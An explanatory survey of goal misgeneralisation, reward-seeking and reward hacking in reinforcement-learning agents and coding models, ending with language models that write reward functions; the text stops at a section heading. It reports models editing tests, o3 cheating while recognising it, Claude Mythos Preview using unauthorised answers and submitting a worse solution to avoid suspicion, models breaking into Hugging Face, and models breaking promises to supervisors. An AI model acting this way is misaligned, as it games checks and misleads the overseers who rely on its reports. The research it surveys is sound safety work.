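The agent trains only on levels where the two policies earn the same reward, so training longer on those levels would not distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

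Inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others, determines which of the equally rewarded goals the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. For example, an agent can learn to run to the right without learning to recognise a coin.

There were also more than two candidate goals. The algorithm trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates the return from each state. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different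 substitutes for the coin.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, even though it barely changed the reward for running right. If an agent that always runs right picks up 55.5% of randomly placed coins, it misses the coin in fewer than 1% of all training levels and earns 9.91 points on average instead of 10.

The misleading cue can also be another agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, an expert that knew the order was also present, so following the expert worked as well as knowing the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert despite the negative reward.

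A language model can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every question in the biased training set was option A. Each reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

Greater skill does not correct a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased estimate of what is rewarding. A better model of the environment would make the agent less clumsy, but also better at planning towards the wrong goal.

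### Forecasting the goal from the training history

When two goals earn the same reward, a designer might still hope to predict which one a network will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite in their own mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used the same learning algorithm (PPO) and networks designed for images, yet a rule of thumb from one maze evidently can't be relied on in another.

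Brown and Young did find a pattern that allows forecasts within their own set-up. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. For each of the 108 agents trained without a distracting second object, they fitted a score to each object. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting.

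Their forecasting method treats an object's score as the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its shape. Training raises the score of the target object to a fixed level, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed level is 5 and shape gains four times as much as colour. Training on a red cross then gives 4 to "cross" and 1 to "red". The odds that the agent reaches a blue cross before a red ring should be $e^{4-1}$, or about 20 to 1.

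If we then train the same agent on the red ring, that object already has a score of 1 for being red, so training has to add only 4 more, 0.8 to "red" and 3.2 to "ring". "Cross" still has its score of 4 from the first stage. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent should choose the cross about twice as often, even though its most recent target was a ring.

Brown and Young observed these effects in real agents. Goals from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both targets grew stronger and limited what the agent learned about the new feature. The full method also allows for confusion between features and uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

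This is progress on predictability, but it required training hundreds of agents in one kind of maze, with one random seed each. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture the effect of order. A designer would also need to know which features matter, and nobody has a list of those features for a realistic task.

### What a better reward can and cannot fix

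Fixing the CoinRun agent would have required changing the training levels, because no change to the reward would have worked. The designer could have added a penalty for reaching the end without the coin, but that never happens in the training levels, so the penalty would never have applied.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) automated the search for useful levels. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 reward per level on average, so ordinary training provides little incentive to correct this behavior.

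Their approach uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

On a level where the cheese is far from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1. A second program looks for levels with high regret and keeps training the mouse on them, so levels that were rare become common in training. The researchers proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

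In practice the method helped but did not always work. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three games unless at least about 10% of levels separated the goals, and in the third unless at least about 1% did. In the cheese game, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely possible outside small mazes.

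The more practical versions estimate that maximum from the agent's best return so far on the level. If the agent has never done well there, its estimated regret is small and the program skips a level it should have chosen. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one such version did worse than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels it finds, which are the situations a designer is least likely to have considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this point about written rewards in general. Better reward design can remove errors from rewarding the wrong thing, even in rare situations, but it can't determine which goal a network will learn when several goals earn the same reward in every training situation.

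A person can also supply the extra information. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to collect images from 50 new levels, without any rewards, and form two hypotheses about the goal. A person still had to identify the right one, but this took only one well-chosen question, a choice between two pictures. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

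### Whether agents end up pursuing reward

More varied levels can place the coin away from the end, but getting it still always earns the reward. An agent whose goal was the reward itself would therefore do well on every training level, however the designer varied them. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such an agent.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy's habits and need not become the policy's goal. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it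 into a robot that no longer puts rubbish away.

Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as in CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this with a small simulated policy. Training made a trait more common even though it was only correlated with reward, but it could not increase a trait that no action displayed. By the same logic, reward-seeking has to occur at least sometimes before training can strengthen it.

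Turner's argument was about algorithms like PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Critics reply that the most capable agents will also plan ahead using a model of the world, and that such agents are much more likely to aim for reward. Turner has since conceded that language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner now gives reward-seeking a higher probability than in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

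*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that larger-scale training should favour agents that pursue reward, because working out what the grader wants earns high reward under almost any reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward itself, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

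*Physics of RL*, a post on a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that training on more varied tasks can lead an agent to reason about reward. In the model, an agent either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific habits, and training strengthens whichever earns more. What the agent learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the habits, it replaces them once the tasks are varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed.

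The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One commenter objects that reasoning about reward may be useless without the task-specific skill, in which case it would be a drawback and training should not favour it. If the model is right, though, the varied training that remedies the CoinRun problem also favours the one rival goal that variety can't rule out.

The behaviour seen so far mostly fits both views. A model that cheats on a test may be seeking reward, or it may have learned a habit of cutting corners. Written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous too, since "reward" can be shorthand for doing well. The agent that followed the anti-expert looks like evidence for Turner's view, but unlike a language model, it had not read about reward.

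A better test makes an agent choose between finishing a task without reward and getting reward without finishing the task. Turner would accept that a system not told or trained to maximise reward seeks it if the system chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments with language models in which researchers control how much it helps a model to reason about reward, then vary the number of training tasks. If its hypothesis is right, models trained on more tasks should need less of an initial tendency to reason about reward for that reasoning to take over.

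## Coding models rewarded for passing tests

CoinRun's reward was correct because the game could check whether the agent had reached the coin. AI developers have looked for equally reliable checks to train language models. They started with mathematics problems that have known answers and programming tasks that come with tests, which are short programs that run the code on an example and check the result. Developers call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and OpenAI's o1 began the current wave of it in 2024.

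In a typical task, the model gets a copy of a software project with a bug and a request to fix it. It can read files, edit them and run commands. When it finishes, a program called the grader runs the tests. Some tests failed before the fix and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A reward this sparse would teach an untrained agent nothing, but a language model already knows how to program, so some of its attempts succeed. Algorithms such as GRPO have the model attempt each task many times and compare the results. Attempt $i$ gets the score

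$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If 2 of 64 attempts pass, each of those two scores about 5.6 and each of the others about −0.18. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, there is no difference to learn from.

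Rewarding a model for passing tests looks safer than the weighted sums that researchers wrote for driving. The designer has no weights to choose, and there is no shaping reward that the model can collect repeatedly without finishing the task. Passing the tests is also close to what the user wants, and the grader applies the same standard to every attempt.

Tests check only examples. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers earns the full reward. The grader is also a program, often on the computer the model is working on. A model that can edit files may therefore be able to edit the tests, whereas the agent playing CoastRunners could exploit its game's scoring rule but not rewrite it.

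The scoring formula makes this worse on hard tasks. If none of the 64 attempts solves a task but one passes by cheating, that attempt scores about 7.9, which is more than an honest solution would score if two attempts had passed. It is also the only attempt that training makes more likely.

### What a task and its grader cost

Building these tasks has become an industry. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell environments. The prices below come from those interviews, except the price of a simple website copy, which the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reported.

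| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for the model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The figures are rough because they rely on what a few buyers and sellers remember, but the total is clearly large. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train one product, ChatGPT Agent, and 300 copies would cost about $6 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

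A cheap task can therefore waste more money than it saves. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what a laboratory spends on training with a single task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. Five runs cost $2,400, or twelve times the price of a $200 task. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast for a year ahead, based on fivefold annual growth. If attempts were a fifth as long, the five runs would cost $480.

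The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A model might look up the solution or find it in a later version of the same project. One founder said checking for this takes "many many iterations". The process resembles the old loop of writing a reward, training a policy and revising the reward, but the designer now revises a grader instead of a set of reward weights.

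Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 73% of the time. A task that the model never solves might be impossible, so a careful seller has another person solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop it for harder ones.

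One founder said that experts who can write tasks are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher mentioned the difficulty of making sure contractors don't have a language model write the tasks. Even a sound grader doesn't measure some of what a good programmer cares about, because solutions that pass the same tests can differ in how well they are designed.

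### How often models cheat

How often a single model cheats varies widely between tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports tests of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the other, RE-Bench, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

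METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have led the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the model on them with different software. Someone who knew only how OpenAI had trained o3 could not have predicted whether its cheating rate would be 0.7% or 100%.

The counts are probably too low. METR looked for cheating in an older model's runs by checking unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but the transcript reader found two others and the score check found one other. METR also did some overcounting, since it included attempts to read stored answers that did not exist.

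Unlike the agent that played CoastRunners, o3 could usually recognise that it was cheating. METR showed it one of its cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. On one task, METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. It did so in most runs when the prompt asked it to solve the task as intended or told it not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

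METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way. But people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

No reward depended on o3's scores in these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 learned in training, where similar behaviour probably earned reward. o3 might also have cheated on some tasks because they resembled puzzles that allow unusual solutions.

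Newer models still cheat, but it is unclear whether they do so more often than older ones. Barber and Denain write that models became better at avoiding reward hacking over the preceding year, and *SpecBench* found smaller gaps between scores on visible and hidden tests in stronger models. But in June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. These comparisons use different tasks and ways of detecting cheating, so they can all be right.

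Cheating may also be getting harder to detect. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes training language models in four controlled environments with built-in shortcuts, such as overstating how certain an answer was or changing an exposed score. In some cases, models used the shortcuts more often while their normal performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only normal performance would have seen no problem.

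One way to discourage cheating is to have another model read each attempt and subtract reward when it finds cheating. But this makes the monitor part of the reward function, so training also strengthens any cheating that the monitor misses. METR would rather use the monitor to find weaknesses in the grader and then fix them.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) describes another option. When a monitor detects cheating, the model still learns from that attempt, but only in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. Deleting them could also remove cheating that the monitor missed. The researchers have so far tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

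### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

SimHack could forecast when a known form of cheating would take over during training, but not what else a model would learn from being rewarded for it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment, or harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Hu, Ward and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models trained into cheating on tasks may go on to sabotage research.

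The wording of the training prompts affected how far the misbehaviour spread. Developers using inoculation prompting tell the model during training that the unintended behaviour is acceptable. The grader still rewards the same code, but a model that cheats is no longer defying its instructions, so it doesn't learn from the reward to defy them elsewhere.

This matters for predictability because the prompt is not part of the reward function, so two developers with identical graders could train models that cheat equally often but behave differently elsewhere. Inoculation is only a partial remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that inoculation can still lead to unwanted behaviour in other situations.

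Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas that the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training on a narrow set of tasks can therefore have broad effects, good or bad, and a developer has to look for them well outside those tasks.

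### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and acts on it, from reward hacking. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model could also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider storing the test answers in its code, decide that a grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly. Its code would then look no different from that of a model trying only to help.

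*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes such models by changing what they believe about the grader. The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe an imaginary preference. In one collection, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

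The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. When the researchers described only one preference at a time, models often attributed it to other people too. A model whose goal was to please users might then follow the grader's preference because it predicted that users shared it.

For a feature such as double quotation marks, the measure compares the odds that the two copies use it:

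$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model uses the feature when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $q$ is how often it does so when it believes the opposite. A positive result means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an o3 training run that included no safety training. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) on three matters of coding style, training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly. Preferences between the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other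 two.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task completed, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
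| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. This means that believing the grader wanted the task completed roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task completed left the model about as dishonest as before. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. The researchers suspect that all the documents pushed the models somewhat towards honesty, because the documents mention honesty so often.

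The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one question about coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more.

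In an earlier check, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, to see whether the method could identify whom each was trained to please. It did on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and note that it still favoured users more than the original model did.

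They list other limits. The evidence for a rise comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Models did not always recall the documents during the tasks. More capable models may notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act.

In a December 2026 reply, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not replicate. This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the documents did not work as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably.

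Two days after vigji's post, Meinke, who supervised the original study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may be an exception. Meinke's main evidence is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that, so Meinke thinks the models must have reasoned their way to it in pursuit of a high score. A general habit of getting round obstacles might also explain it. The original study offers more direct evidence of reward-seeking in the models' written reasoning, where the o3 checkpoints discussed their graders in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out.

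### Which traits training makes more common

To predict such changes, a developer needs a rule for which traits training will strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives one and shows that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, so $\bar{z}$ is the share of answers with the trait. A training update multiplies each answer's probability by $w$, which averages 1. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped to produce them.

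As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 answers to a task contain reasoning about the grader. Of those 20, 15 pass the tests, compared with 40 of the other 80. If training kept only the answers that pass, the share containing such reasoning would rise from 20% to 27% (15 of 55). More training on the same task would not raise this share further, because every remaining answer already passes.

But reasoning about the grader can carry over to other tasks. If it gives the same advantage on a second task, its share rises from 27% to 36%, and to almost two thirds after five tasks. A trick that works on only one task gains nothing from the other four. This matches the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking.

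The paper tested its equation on language models trained with GRPO, and the estimates closely followed the measured changes. But the equation describes only one update at a time, and a developer has to keep sampling answers from the model during training to apply it. This makes the equation more useful for explaining a change under way than for forecasting the result months ahead.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked it on several training set-ups. The team's members come from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the Apollo authors endorse the wider research agenda.

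Geodesic, a research group, uses another toy model to show that the outcome also depends on which strategies a model already uses when reinforcement learning begins, since common strategies get more chances to earn reward. In the invented example, reasoning about the grader started at 20% and reached almost two thirds after five tasks. If it had started at 0.1%, reaching that level would have taken 19 tasks.

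The text a model is trained on can shift this starting point. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude tends to cheat but didn't show it cheating. This training could raise or lower how much the models cheated. The researchers describe the results as preliminary, but if the results hold, a forecast based only on the tasks and the grader leaves out an important influence on the model's behavior.

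A developer could correctly predict that a model will care about its score and still not know its exact goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that lead a model to do well in training. One model might want a high reward for the whole task, while another might want training to reinforce its current action. Both could pass the same tests with the same code, so to learn which motive a model has, a developer would have to find a situation where the two motives lead to different actions.

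## Language models that write reward functions

A language model can also write reward functions for other agents, instead of a human designer. Robotics researchers have used models this way since 2023, mostly in simulation. A model can try far more candidate reward functions than a person can. So far this has removed much of the labour of reward design, but the resulting policies are still almost as hard to predict.

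### From a task description to revised code

Most of these systems share the loop that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, without any reward that came with it. It writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The system runs each program briefly to catch coding errors.
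3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that passes.
4. The system scores the policies and keeps the reward behind the best one.
5. The language model receives that reward and a report on how training went, and writes a new batch.

In one round, the model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the checks. The policy trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

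The researchers also tried a stricter check before training, which tested whether the reward gave an expert's run a higher return than a random policy's run. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so they dropped it. The model evidently doesn't make mistakes that crude, and the remaining differences between candidates show up only in training. The system therefore still has to train an agent on each candidate, as Singh and colleagues did.

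### Eureka and the human baseline

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work with GPT-4. The researchers ran the search five times for each task, and in each search GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per round for five rounds. After each round, GPT-4 received a record of how the value of every term in the best reward had changed during training. The prompt included advice on using these values, such as rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term that hardly changed, because the algorithm could not optimise it as written. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task metric instead, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

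Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52%. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards.

The 83% seems to include ties, since Ma and colleagues write that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. Eureka had an advantage in the comparison because it chose among up to 400 rewards per task using the same metric that decided the result. The human rewards also had an advantage, because people had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for them. That tuning could matter a lot, given that Booth and colleagues' rankings barely held up when the discount factor changed.

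Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. That fits the hungry-thirsty grid, where everyone knew that food and water mattered, but half the rewards still failed.

The generated code is fairly easy to read, and reading it can turn up surprises. In one task, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For an angular speed $v$ above 5, the code subtracts

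$$e^{-10\,(v-5)}$$

from the reward. This is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The penalty is therefore largest just above the limit and practically disappears when the object spins faster, the opposite of what GPT-4 described. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score came from a single training run, so the rise may be chance, but a system that looks only at scores would keep the term either way.

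### Four corrections to a running robot

Eureka needs a task metric to choose between rewards, and the metric may not capture what people want. Ma and colleagues showed this with a simulated humanoid whose task was to run as fast as possible. A person watched each policy and typed a comment in everyday language, which replaced the automatic report.

The first reward produced forward squat jumps. After the person commented on this, the robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck walking. The next reward made it hop on one foot. The reward after that no longer included the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it again.

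Twenty students then compared videos of the corrected policy and the best policy from the automatic search. In the first version of Ma and colleagues' paper, the automatic policy ran at a speed of 7.53 and the corrected one at 5.58, but 15 of the 20 students preferred the corrected one. The correction took only four comments and one candidate per round. The person did not have to write code but had to watch the robot, because each fix brought a new problem that was not obvious from the comment or the code.

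### The bill for one search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, presents the BIRD benchmark and gives an example search budget. The search runs for five rounds with ten candidate reward functions each, and training a policy on each candidate takes one million simulated steps. Finding one reward function therefore takes 50 policies and 50 million steps.

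This search tests about twelve times as many rewards as the participants in Booth and colleagues' study, who tried 4.1 on average. It needs a fifth of the 243 million steps in Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search of a tiny grid, because the language model starts from plausible rewards. But the example trains only one policy per candidate, and chance can make a good reward look bad. Training five policies per candidate would give more reliable scores but take 250 million steps.

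The team's own searches used eight candidates per round, or 40 policies for most methods. They ran them on four sets of simulated tasks: simple moving bodies in Gym MuJoCo, a robot arm in Meta-World, a robot that cares for a patient in Assistax, and a humanoid with dexterous hands in *HumanoidBench* (2024). Dividing their totals by the number of searches gives these rough costs:

| Benchmark | Training steps per search | Computing time per search |
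|---|---|---|
| Gym MuJoCo | 40 million | About 4 hours on 8 virtual processors |
| Meta-World | 40 million | 5 to 6 hours on 8 virtual processors |
| Assistax | 800 million | About 7.5 hours on one H200 GPU |
| HumanoidBench | 40 million | About 24 hours on one H200 GPU |

The language models used about 2.2 billion tokens over about 1,500 searches, or 1.5 million per search. At $15 per million tokens, the price in Mechanize's estimate for coding tasks, the tokens for each search cost about $22. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a humanoid search costs less than $100 in all, which is probably less than the cost of an engineer for a day.

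This leaves out the team's failed attempts while developing its methods, as well as the work of building the simulator, describing the task, choosing a metric and watching the result. It also depends on a fast simulator, because running a real robot for 40 million steps is expensive.

### Thirty design choices, four clear benefits

Since Eureka, researchers have proposed many refinements of the loop but tested them with different language models, tasks and training budgets. BIRD rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and compared six of them on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward.

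REvolve, which evolves reward functions in several separate populations, did best overall. None of the other five methods consistently beat the rest. One of them, CARD, trained about a tenth as many policies and did worse, but by less than expected given the difference in computing.

The team then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

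- scoring each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model its feedback as a summary
- using task success as the score
- showing the model four turns of its earlier work.

Giving the model the simulator's source code was not among them, nor was the term-by-term feedback that Ma and colleagues found so useful. Such choices may still help on some tasks, because the effects varied widely and nine tasks are too few to detect a small average benefit. But with 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level, we would expect almost one apparent benefit by chance alone.

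Later rounds also brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted a reward's weights rather than its structure. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, writing 16 candidates at once worked about as well as producing the same number over several rounds of revision. On three of the harder tasks, writing them all at once did worst.

Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with each benchmark. The team measured distance on a scale where 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, the average distance started at about 0.2 or 0.3 for every method they checked and rose slightly over five rounds. The distance had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. A designer who compared a new reward with a trusted one would therefore learn little about which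 would train the better policy.

### High scores for flailing and hopping

Two members of the team watched 257 clips of trained policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had done the task and, for most clips, rated how natural it looked, meaning how close its behaviour came to what they expected.

On HumanoidBench, the tasks were walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check that this was not just a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward.

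The hand-written policies show that much of the fault lies with the human-written reference reward. Most of the methods used that reward to choose between candidates, so they favored policies that scored well on a flawed measure. A human designer with the same measure and computing power might have ended up with the same gaits.

An odd gait may be harmless, but a simulated robot in Assistax used enough force to cause severe pain. Its task was to scratch a simulated patient's itch, and it earned a good reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark score could easily fail to reveal this too. It is the share of 1,000 steps in which the tool is on target and the contact force meets a condition, so a single step of such force lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

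Only two people, both authors on the paper, rated the clips. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. On the about 20 clips that both rated, their ratings correlated well on whether the robot had done the task (0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). On HumanoidBench there was little room for disagreement, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Unnatural movement was less common elsewhere. Of the 75 clips that raters thought completed the task, 11 (15%) looked clearly unnatural.

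### A judge that watches the video

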